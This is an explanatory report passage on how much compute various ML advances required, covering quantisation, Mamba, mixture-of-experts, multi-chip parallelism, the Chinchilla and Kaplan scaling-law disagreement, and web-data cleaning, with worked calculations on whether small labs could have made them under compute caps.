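The other three methods use quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. The simplest 8-bit version divides the range up to the largest value into 127 equal steps and rounds every number to the nearest step. If the values are 0.2, −0.5 and 60, each step is 0.47, so 0.2 becomes 0. This is how extreme values made earlier 8-bit methods fail in larger models. LLM.int8() uses 16 bits for the few columns that contain extreme values and 8 bits for the rest, which hold more than 99.9% of the values.

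GPTQ rounds parameters one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error. Suppose two parameters are both 0.4, their inputs are always equal, and only whole numbers are allowed. Rounding each separately gives 0 and 0, so their combined effect falls from 0.8 to 0. If the program instead rounds the first to 0 and adds the lost 0.4 to the second, the second becomes 0.8 and rounds to 1, so the combined effect is 1, much closer to the original 0.8. Elias Frantar and colleagues used GPTQ to quantise a model with 175 billion parameters in about four hours on one A100.

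QLoRA stores a model's parameters in 4-bit form, keeps them fixed, and trains a small number of new ones. Tim Dettmers and colleagues used it to adapt Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary 16-bit training would have needed more than 780 gigabytes.

Quantisation changes the output, so its inventors had to test it on large models, but did not have to train those models. By the 6ND rule, Meta had used about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train the LLaMA model, nearly 900 times Barnett's figure for FlashAttention. If a compute cap prevented anyone from training such models, small labs could still use the ones already released, but could not test whether a quantisation method works on larger ones.

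### Mamba and the cost of changing the mathematics

Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University and Tri Dao, by then at Princeton, published Mamba in December 2023. It replaces attention with a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text. In simplified form, each number h in the summary changes with every new token x:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

The network calculates a and b from the current token, so it can keep some information and let other information fade. This resembles the memory of an LSTM, but a and b do not depend on the previous state. That makes it possible to combine two steps into one of the same form:

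h₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

A chip can combine many pairs of steps at once, then pairs of the results, and so on, instead of processing the text one token at a time. The summary stays the same size however long the text is, whereas a transformer's stored keys and values keep growing. Gu and Dao also borrowed from FlashAttention by keeping the summary in fast memory and recalculating intermediate results in the backward pass.

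They could test this program's speed as easily as FlashAttention's. But a fixed-size summary has to discard information that attention would keep, and only training could show how much this harms a language model. They trained their largest model, which had 2.8 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this took 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about eight times Barnett's figure for FlashAttention. The model did better than transformers of the same size.

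That left open how larger models would perform. In 2024 a team led by Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Each of the longest runs took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which would occupy eight H100s for eight months at rated speed. The pure state-space models matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse at copying from a text they were given and learning from examples in it. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on average across 12 standard tests.

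## Mixture-of-experts and training across many chips

Mixture-of-experts reduces the computation needed to run a model with many parameters, because each token passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The rest must still be in memory, so developers usually spread a large model of this kind over many chips. Inventors of such models, and of other ways to divide a model among chips, have more often needed many chips at once than a large total number of operations.

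### How the router chooses experts

An ordinary transformer layer has one feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many, called experts, and a small router that calculates a score for each expert from the token x. Softmax turns the scores into weights p. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest weights and adds up their weighted outputs:

y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

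Suppose experts A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token, and k is 2. Softmax gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer runs only A and B for this token, and its output is 0.64 times A's output plus 0.24 times B's.

Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, describe a model with 16.4 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 2.8 billion. All but one of its layers have 66 small experts. Every token uses two of them, called shared experts, and the router picks six of the other 64. A token therefore uses 8/66 of the expert parameters and all of the remaining ones, such as those for attention. If the experts hold E billion parameters and the rest of the model holds R billion,

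E + R = 16.4

(8/66)E + R = 2.8

This gives about 15.5 billion for E and 0.9 billion for R. With 2.8 billion active parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, training takes 3.4 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule. A dense model of the same total size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. The mixture-of-experts model saves no memory over that dense model. At two bytes each, its parameters take up 33 gigabytes, compared with 5.6 gigabytes for a dense model with 2.8 billion parameters.

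### Load balancing and communication

Without a correction, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts learn faster, so the router sends them even more tokens. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) trained a model with 256 experts in which the busiest received 17.8 times the average load. A penalty for imbalance cut this to 1.14 times. It also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 39.8 to 35.6.

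Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, use a simpler penalty:

penalty = α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average weight. With four experts and an even load, N × Σ fᵢPᵢ is 4 × 4 × ¼ × ¼ = 1. If one expert gets every token with a weight of 1, the result is 4. The Google team set α to 0.01 so that the penalty would not overwhelm the main task.

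Even a small penalty can push tokens away from the experts that suit them best. DeepSeek researchers therefore replaced the penalty with an adjustable number for each expert, called a bias. As *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains, the program adds the bias to the expert's score before choosing the top k. After each batch, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. If B's bias in the example above fell to −1.2, its score would drop from 1 to −0.2, and the token would go to A and C.

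Balance matters most when the experts are on different chips, because the other chips have to wait for the slowest one. Tokens must also travel between chips. In the DeepSeek model, each token is represented by 2,048 numbers, or about 4 kilobytes. If its six chosen experts were all on other chips, each layer would involve sending 25 kilobytes and receiving 25 back. Over 27 layers, that is 1.3 megabytes per token, or 24 terabytes for a training batch of 18 million tokens, not counting the backward pass. Dai and colleagues avoided this traffic by keeping all of a layer's experts on one chip, which is impossible for the largest models.

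In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) measured how much time Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, spent exchanging tokens. The exchange took 16% of the time spent in the transformer and expert layers with 128 TPU cores and 36% with 2,048.

### From sixteen chips to thousands

Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan at MIT published the original mixture-of-experts idea in 1991 with Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. Google developed the versions that made it practical for large models. Later, MegaBlocks and OLMoE made the method easier for outsiders to study and use. MegaBlocks is a program from researchers at Stanford, Microsoft and Google, and OLMoE is an open model developed by a team led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

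| Version | Largest model, total parameters | Chips in the main comparison | Measured gain over dense models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's sparse layer, 2017 | 137 billion | 16 Nvidia K40s | About 12-fold in FLOP |
| GShard, 2020 | 600 billion | 2,048 TPU v3 cores | Better translation in a tenth of the chip time |
| Switch Transformer, 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 32 TPU v3 cores | 2.5- to 7-fold in time |
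| MegaBlocks, 2022 | 13 billion | 8 A100s | Up to 2.4-fold in time |
| DeepSeekMoE, 2024 | 145 billion | A100 or H800 clusters | 2.5-fold in FLOP |
| OLMoE, 2024 | 6.9 billion | 256 H100s | About 3-fold in FLOP, 2-fold in time |

The 2017 gain comes from a model with 4.3 billion parameters that slightly outperformed the best earlier LSTM after the same number of passes through the data. Multiplying training time by measured chip speed gives 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the new model and 7.4 × 10¹⁸ for the LSTM. Eight H100s running at their rated speed could do the new model's training computation in 80 seconds.

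Shazeer and colleagues needed far more hardware for their largest model, whose 137 billion parameters would not fit on fewer than 128 K40s. Together, those chips had about half the rated speed of one H100 but as much memory as 19 H100s. The model did slightly worse than one with half as many parameters, possibly because each expert saw too few examples.

GShard's largest model trained in four days and averaged 44.3 BLEU when translating from 100 languages into English. A dense model that trained for six weeks on the same number of cores averaged 36.9. The smallest GShard model scored 36.7 after 5.4 days on 128 cores, whose combined rated speed is about that of eight H100s, and used less than a hundredth of the dense model's chip time. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of experts, because the dense model had 96 layers spread over many chips that had to wait for one another.

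Switch Transformer's gain also depends on which dense model it is compared with. It was seven times faster than a dense model with the same number of operations per token, and Sanderson and colleagues use this figure as the compute-equivalent gain of mixture-of-experts. It was only 2.5 times faster than a larger dense model. Since a developer could have chosen the larger dense model, the lower figure is the better estimate of what mixture-of-experts added. The method did not require a large cluster, and Fedus and colleagues found that even two experts helped.

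DeepSeekMoE's main change was to use smaller experts. Splitting 16 experts into 64 and choosing eight for each token instead of two keeps the amount of calculation the same, but raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to 4.4 billion. It also has shared experts, which hold knowledge needed to process most tokens. When Dai and colleagues switched off the shared expert in a small model and used one more of the other experts instead, loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414.

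That small model had 2 billion parameters and fitted on one GPU. Training it on 100 billion tokens took about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or seven hours on eight H100s at rated speed. Its loss was 1.808, compared with 1.867 for a GShard-style model with the same training compute. The 16-billion-parameter model then roughly matched DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model with 40% of the compute, although it scored lower on the MMLU knowledge test (45.0 compared with 48.2).

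Barnett estimates that the experiments in the paper took 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The 16-billion-parameter run accounts for more than a quarter of this, and each run of the small model for less than 0.2%. A small lab could have found the improvement but would have struggled to repeat the larger tests. Barnett classifies the work as industry research, though Dai was also affiliated with Peking University.

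Balancing the load across experts without a penalty took less compute to develop. In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested the method on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and found that it improved both performance and balance. Barnett puts the compute used at 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would take eight H100s four days at their rated speed.

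Google's software gave every expert a fixed number of places in each batch. With 1,000 tokens, ten experts and a 25% margin, each expert had 125 places, and any further tokens sent to it skipped the layer. MegaBlocks lets the number of places vary, so no token has to skip a layer. OLMoE's developers released their training data, code and logs along with the model. By the 6ND rule, its main training run took about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which would take eight H100s two months at rated speed.

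### Why large-scale use took 26 years

The early versions were not designed to save computation. According to *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022), each expert was originally a whole network, and the result resembled an ensemble. In 2013, David Eigen and colleagues put layers of experts inside a deep network, but still ran every expert for every input. The method could save computation only once the program skipped most of the experts, so the wait for a practical version was shorter than 26 years.

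Shazeer and colleagues gave several reasons why earlier attempts to run only part of a network had failed. GPUs are much slower at switching between alternatives than at arithmetic, so a program has to turn large blocks of the network on or off at once. Dividing each batch among experts also leaves pieces too small for a GPU to process efficiently. If 1,024 tokens each use four of 256 experts, each expert gets only 16 tokens on average. The Google team combined the batches from all its chips, so 16 chips would supply 256 tokens per expert.

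Too little data was another obstacle. Earlier experiments used at most 600,000 images, which weren't enough to train billions of parameters. Google had a collection of news text with about 100 billion words, and adding experts helped more on that collection than on a public one of 829 million words.

A shortage of computing power explains only part of the delay. Nvidia had introduced the K40 in 2013, and a university could have bought 16 of them. Access to data and to engineers who could make many chips work together probably mattered at least as much. Even after 2017, most researchers concentrated on dense transformers, which were simpler and trained more reliably. Interest revived in 2020 with GShard, which included a compiler that divided the work among chips automatically.

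### Splitting a model without changing its mathematics

The simplest way to train on many chips is data parallelism. Every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and the chips average their gradients before each update. This fails when the model is too large for one chip.

**Pipeline parallelism** puts successive layers on successive chips. If the chips process one batch at a time, only one of them works at any moment. GPipe, which Google introduced in 2018, splits the batch into smaller pieces so that the second chip can work on one piece while the first chip starts the next. With p chips and m pieces, the idle share of the time is

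(p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

For four chips, this is 75% with one piece and 20% with twelve.

**Tensor parallelism** splits individual matrices. In Nvidia's Megatron, from 2019, each of eight chips can hold an eighth of a feed-forward network and calculate part of its output. The chips then have to add their parts together in every layer, so the method needs very fast links, usually within one machine.

**ZeRO** removes the duplication in data parallelism. In a common setup, each parameter takes up two bytes, its gradient another two, and the data for the Adam update rule twelve. Those twelve bytes hold a more precise copy of the parameter and Adam's two running averages. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore needs 160 gigabytes on every chip, twice what an H100 holds. ZeRO gives each chip a different share of this data. With 64 chips, the memory needed on each one falls as follows:

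| Data divided among the chips | Calculation, in gigabytes | Memory per chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 + 20 + 120 | 160 GB |
| Adam's data | 20 + 20 + 120/64 | 42 GB |
| Adam's data and gradients | 20 + (20 + 120)/64 | 22 GB |
| Adam's data, gradients and parameters | 160/64 | 2.5 GB |

These figures exclude the intermediate results that training must also store. When ZeRO divides the parameters too, each chip collects a layer's parameters from the others just before using them and discards them afterward. This increases communication by about half. Meta built a similar method, fully sharded data parallelism, into PyTorch, the most widely used deep learning library.

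Small labs benefit too, because full division across eight chips reduces the 160 gigabytes to 20 per chip. ZeRO-Offload, a later method, moves Adam's data and calculations to the computer's ordinary memory and processor. Its developers used it to train a model with 13 billion parameters on one GPU.

### Many chips for a few steps

The table gives Barnett's figures for the main methods of dividing work among chips:

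| Method | Developer | Total FLOP | Hardware, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPipe, 2018 | Google | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 16,189 |
| Megatron tensor parallelism, 2019 | Nvidia | 7.0 × 10²² | 64,000 |
| ZeRO, 2019 | Microsoft | Negligible | 50,000 |
| Pipeline, tensor and data parallelism combined, 2021 | Nvidia and others | Negligible | 479,232 |
| Fully sharded data parallelism, 2023 | Meta | Negligible | 79,872 |
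| Ring Attention, 2023 | University of California, Berkeley | 9.7 × 10²⁰ | 400,000 |
| Zero-bubble pipeline scheduling, 2023 | Sea AI Lab, Singapore | Negligible | 4,992 |

The 3,072 A100s of the 2021 project performed 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in one minute, three-quarters as many as all the experiments in the transformer paper combined. Eight H100s could perform the same number in about an hour, but a test on eight chips would not show whether thousands can exchange data quickly enough to avoid sitting idle.

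A small group with eight chips could check that ZeRO calculates the right gradients and saves the expected amount of memory, but it could not measure delays across 400 chips. A limit on the number of chips would therefore restrict this research much more than a limit on total FLOP. Groups with a limited number of chips would also have less use for methods that coordinate thousands of them, unless they pooled their hardware, for example by training together over the internet.

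Ring Attention, the university method behind Barnett's "context parallelism" entry, divides a long text among chips arranged in a ring. Each chip keeps the queries for its part of the text and passes keys and values to its neighbour while calculating attention. It combines the results block by block, using the running softmax used in FlashAttention. At rated speed, the Berkeley team's hardware could have performed all the paper's operations in 40 minutes. The team could have tested the basic method on a few chips, but needed many to show that it works on extremely long texts.

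Zero-bubble scheduling was developed on much less hardware. In a pipeline's backward pass, each chip calculates one set of gradients that the previous chip requires to continue and another used only to update its own parameters. Penghui Qi and colleagues at Sea AI Lab postponed the second calculation to times when the chip would otherwise be idle. Barnett's figure for their hardware equals 16 A100s, or 32 if he again counted these chips at half their rated speed. DeepSeek later drew on their schedule to train DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips.

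## Compute-optimal scaling laws and the sweeps of training runs behind them

Researchers derive a scaling law by carrying out hundreds of separate training runs and fitting a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. A developer who relies on a wrong formula may waste compute by training too large a model on too little text, or too small a model on too much. A lab with enough time could do the runs one after another on a small machine, whereas inventors of methods for splitting a model across chips needed many chips at once, but only for a few minutes.

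### The best split of a training budget

By the 6ND rule, a developer with a budget of C can double the number of parameters N only by halving the number of training tokens D. DeepMind's Chinchilla researchers modelled the loss with the formula that Ho and colleagues later adapted to measure progress:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Besides the irreducible loss E, the formula adds one term for the model's limited size and one for its limited training. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves a formula with only N to choose:

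L = E + A/Nᵅ + B(6N/C)ᵝ

The loss is lowest where a small change in N no longer affects it, so its derivative is zero. Multiplying that derivative by N gives

αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ

At this point, making the model 1% larger helps exactly as much as giving up 1% of the data hurts. Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)ᵃ and D = (1/G)(C/6)ᵇ

with a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB) raised to the power 1/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a and b are both 0.5, and a developer with 100 times the budget should use ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

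A corrected fit to DeepMind's data gives E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, so a is 0.513 and G is about 0.12. For a budget of 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about nine days at their rated speed, the best model has 7 billion parameters and trains on 143 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter. The table compares this allocation with two other ways of using the same budget.

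| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 0.357 | 0.085 | 2.26 |
| 7 billion | 143 billion | 0.182 | 0.173 | 2.17 |
| 40 billion | 25 billion | 0.099 | 0.328 | 2.24 |

A developer using the best split could match either of the other two models with roughly a third of the compute, even though the differences in loss look small.

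*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. Companies also pay to run their models, so they often train smaller ones for longer. By the same formula, a model with 3.5 billion parameters could match the 7-billion-parameter one with 25% more training compute, and it would cost half as much per token to run.

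### OpenAI's law and DeepMind's correction

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published the first widely used answer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Working mainly at OpenAI, they trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Except when testing a particular setting, they gave every model the same batch size and schedule of 250,000 steps, or 131 billion tokens. Training the largest model on that schedule would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

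"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that the best model size grew in proportion to training compute to the power 0.73. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only twice as much data. The paper concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind trained its 280-billion-parameter Gopher model on 1.1.

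DeepMind then repeated the exercise with larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 of them, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each of a range of model sizes for four different lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. For 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss. The exponent a came out at 0.50.
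- They fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of various sizes with each. Plotted against model size, the losses for each budget formed a valley, and the lowest point marked the best size. This gave an exponent of 0.49.
- They fitted the formula for L to all the final losses at once, which gave 0.46.

All three results imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. They also imply that the best model for Gopher's training budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. To test this prediction, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion. It answered 67.6% of the questions in the MMLU knowledge test correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the test's 57 subjects. It also needs a quarter as much computation per token to run.

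The better split was one of several differences between the two models. DeepMind also trained Chinchilla with AdamW instead of Adam, stored a more precise copy of its parameters and changed the tokenizer slightly. In a test with 680 million parameters, AdamW and the more precise copy clearly improved the model on their own. A smaller experiment isolates the split better. With a budget of 10²¹ FLOP and the same settings, Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model of the size Kaplan's law implied, 4.7 billion parameters, and one of the size their own law implied, 2.8 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

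Barnett's total for the sweep averages about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per run. Eight H100s at rated speed would take nine hours to do that much computation, so the average run was well within a small lab's means.

### Why the sweep needed so many runs

A finished run gives the loss for one combination of model size and data, so researchers must train several model sizes at each compute budget to find the one with the lowest loss. The loss changes little near that minimum. In the worked example, doubling the model to 14 billion parameters and halving the data raises the loss by only 0.011. Repeating the same run with different random starting values can change the loss by about 0.002, which can noticeably shift the apparent minimum. Researchers also need several budgets to see how the minimum moves.

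Learning-rate schedules increase the number of runs a sweep needs. The learning rate sets how far each step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until the end of training, because smaller steps late in training reduce the loss. A model a tenth of the way through a long run is still training at a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than that of a model whose schedule was designed to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues found that performance suffered noticeably when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run, so they could not use the early part of a long run in place of a short one.

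The main reason for using large models is that errors in the exponent grow with extrapolation. At 10²¹ FLOP, the two laws gave model sizes of 4.7 and 2.9 billion parameters, a ratio of 1.6. Gopher's budget was 576 times larger. Extending both laws to that budget gives

4.7 billion × 576^0.73 ≈ 485 billion

2.9 billion × 576^0.50 ≈ 69 billion

The ratio has grown to seven. A sweep that covers only small budgets has to determine the exponent very precisely to be useful at large ones.

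A power law may also not hold exactly. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their compute range, the projections differed, which suggested that at very large compute budgets the best models might be even smaller than their main result implied. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million.

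### How small experiments explained OpenAI's error

Two years after the Chinchilla paper, three groups using far less compute found errors in it, although these arguments suggest that only a large lab could have found the original result.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's law and then removed its flaws one at a time. The team came from Tel Aviv University, the University of Washington and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two public datasets. The table shows the exponent a after each change.

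| Procedure | RefinedWeb data | OpenWebText2 data |
|---|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the final layer's computation | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the schedule to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune other settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 0.52 |

OpenAI had not counted the computation in the final layer, which turns a network's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It therefore underestimated the total by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest, which changed the slope of the trend. Its warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the best total training time for some small models, so these models had to train for too long to get past it. Its fixed batch size was also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates.

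The 0.84 and 0.86 in the table correspond to an exponent of 0.88 that OpenAI measured directly. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the batch-size problem and adjusted for it mathematically, which gave their published exponent of 0.73. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they tuned the batch size but restored the other two flaws.

DeepMind had instead attributed the difference between its law and OpenAI's to a mismatch between learning-rate schedules and run lengths. In these experiments, fixing that mismatch changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final procedure reached the right answer with a learning rate that never fell. DeepMind's law was therefore right, but its explanation of why OpenAI's differed was largely wrong.

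*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), by Pearce of Microsoft Research and Song of MIT, required almost no training. Pearce and Song took DeepMind's published formula for loss and redid the calculations without the embedding parameters, which represent the tokens of the vocabulary. OpenAI had excluded these parameters because this made its trends cleaner. They hardly matter in a large model, but can be more than half of the total in a small one. When Pearce and Song simulated models in OpenAI's size range, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's published 0.73, even though DeepMind's formula has an exponent of about 0.5.

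Pearce and Song then checked this with five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. They missed the warm-up problem, but both groups identified the incomplete parameter count as the largest source of error.

DeepMind had also made a mistake. Its fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while its other two methods implied about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI investigated this in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they extracted the coordinates of the points in one of DeepMind's charts and worked out each model's loss from the colour of its point. They then excluded five outliers and refitted the formula to the remaining 240 points.

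The new constants, which the worked example above uses, imply about 20 tokens per parameter. One of the lead researchers later confirmed that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. DeepMind had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to bias the predictions. One clue that the fit was faulty was that DeepMind had reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

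| Study | Organisations | Models trained | Total FLOP | Time on eight H100s at rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | DeepMind | Over 400, up to 16 billion parameters | 1.05 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| Porian and colleagues, 2024 | Tel Aviv, Washington, Jülich | Over 900 runs, up to 901 million parameters | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 4.4 days |
| Pearce and Song, 2024 | Microsoft Research, MIT | Five sizes in the main test, up to 4.6 million parameters | About 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 16 seconds |
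| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Epoch AI | None | None | – |

The times at rated speed are especially optimistic for small models, which use chips inefficiently. Porian and colleagues used 22,300 hours of A100 time, so their chips ran at about 12% of their rated speed. At the same utilisation, eight H100s would need about five weeks, which is still manageable for a small lab. The team describes its experiments as similar in scale to OpenAI's in 2020.

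### Whether a small lab could have found the law first

All three groups depended on DeepMind's sweep. Besiroglu and colleagues reused its data, and Pearce and Song started from its formula. Porian and colleagues trained their own models, but they knew which exponent they were trying to explain. Without that target, they might have stopped too soon. After they corrected the warm-up, a straight line fitted their results almost perfectly, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.62 for the exponent on one dataset, and nothing in the fit showed that the right value was near 0.5. The largest budget in their main experiments was about 1/23,000 of Chinchilla's. When extrapolating from that budget to Chinchilla's, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the predicted model size by a factor of 2.7.

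Before the researchers tuned the settings for each model size, the lowest loss at each budget did not follow a curve that predicted the results of larger runs, which could have warned a careful team that something was wrong. After tuning, the lowest losses did follow such a curve, and the researchers' law also predicted a size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. The core experiment on one dataset, including the tuning, took about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1% of DeepMind's total.

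A small lab with good experimental habits could therefore have found the law in 2020, but persuading others would have been harder. Companies were already using OpenAI's result to design the largest models, and a lab whose biggest model had 901 million parameters would have been asking them to change training runs hundreds or thousands of times larger than its own. DeepMind had enough compute to settle the matter by training Chinchilla.

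### Cheaper sweeps and settings that transfer

The later work also showed how to run sweeps with less compute. With a constant learning rate, researchers can measure the loss at many points during one run instead of starting a new run for each length. Porian and colleagues doubled the compute budget at each step of their sweep, so all the smaller budgets together added up to about as much as the largest. Because the smaller budgets needed no runs of their own, an experiment took 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 3.0 × 10²⁰. A constant rate gives a worse final model, but it was good enough to find the best split. Pearce and Song describe an alternative from Hägele and colleagues, who kept the rate constant for most of a run and added several short decays. This reproduced the results of separate full schedules with less compute.

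Developers also choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. Trying many combinations on a full-size model would take many times the compute of training it once, so they look for settings on small models that they can transfer to larger ones.

Porian and colleagues did this with 642 runs of six models, none larger than 221 million parameters. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and a setting called β₂, which controls how long earlier steps count in AdamW's running average of squared gradients. The best values changed smoothly with model size. Between 5 million and 901 million parameters, the learning rate fell from 0.013 to 0.0024, and the batch grew from 20 passages to 640. The team used the trend to choose settings for the largest model, then tested 12 other combinations on it and found none that did better.

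This tuning took 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The team says in hindsight that it could have found similar settings with 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or half an hour on eight H100s at rated speed, by using models of up to 57 million parameters and a simple rule for β₂. Yang, Hu and colleagues had proposed another approach in 2021, in *Tuning Large Neural Networks via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer*. Their method adjusts a network's starting values and learning rates according to its width, so that the best settings for a narrow network remain close to the best for a wide one.

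Trends in batch size and learning rate do not carry over perfectly from one lab to another. DeepSeek had fitted its own formulas for its first large language model. They gave batch sizes within 60% of those Porian and colleagues predicted, but the learning rates differed by a factor of two to three, possibly because the two teams used different weight decay.

### Why companies keep running their own sweeps

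The best split can also depend on the data. DeepMind measured an exponent of 0.50 on a public collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code. DeepSeek found 0.58 on OpenWebText2 and concluded that better data favours larger models. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek's models had seen some of the text more than once. MiniCPM, a Chinese family of small models, did best with more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla, which its developers credited to improvements in model design. Porian and colleagues used most of those improvements and still found a ratio close to Chinchilla's. Nobody has fully explained these disagreements, so a company about to spend heavily on a training run has reason to measure the split for its own data and design.

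Meta ran its own sweep for Llama 3 in 2024, two years after DeepMind published its law. Barnett puts that sweep at 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, or about three months on eight H100s at rated speed. Designs with extra choices need even larger sweeps. For mixture-of-experts models, for example, researchers must vary the number of experts as well as model size and data. In an early DeepMind sweep of such models, Clark and colleagues found that adding experts helped less as models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that Clark's team, like OpenAI, trained every model on the same number of tokens, and may therefore have underestimated the benefit of adding experts.

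University groups still run sweeps on a much smaller scale. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each architecture. They fitted trends to runs above 10¹⁶ FLOP and extrapolated them to the compute budgets of 2023, so a small error in their exponents would grow in the same way as OpenAI's.

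A lab with a tight compute cap would have less need for an accurate scaling law. According to the corrected formula, following OpenAI's law with a budget of 10²¹ FLOP wastes only about 10% of the compute. At the scale of 2023's large models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to DeepMind's law made training 3.7 times as compute-efficient.

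## Better training data

Developers can use a scaling law to choose how many tokens to train a model on, but not which ones. By the 6ND rule, a token from a cookie warning takes as much compute to train on as a token from a textbook, so developers can reach the same ability with less compute by removing the cookie warnings. In small models, better public datasets have saved more compute since 2019 than better architectures and training methods have. Universities, nonprofits and open projects produced part of this gain, but some of it depends on text that much larger models wrote or graded.

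### Cleaning web pages

Most public training text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a nonprofit has been collecting since 2007. The archive includes plain text extracted from the pages, but this text still contains menus and other clutter. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with the output of two other extraction programs by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each of the three versions. On an average of 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model trained on Common Crawl's own text scored 20.7, and the other two scored 24.1 and 24.5.

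Web text is also repetitive. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) found that duplicate paragraphs made up 70% of a Common Crawl snapshot. Its program turns each paragraph into a short code and drops any paragraph whose code has already appeared, so it catches only near-exact copies.

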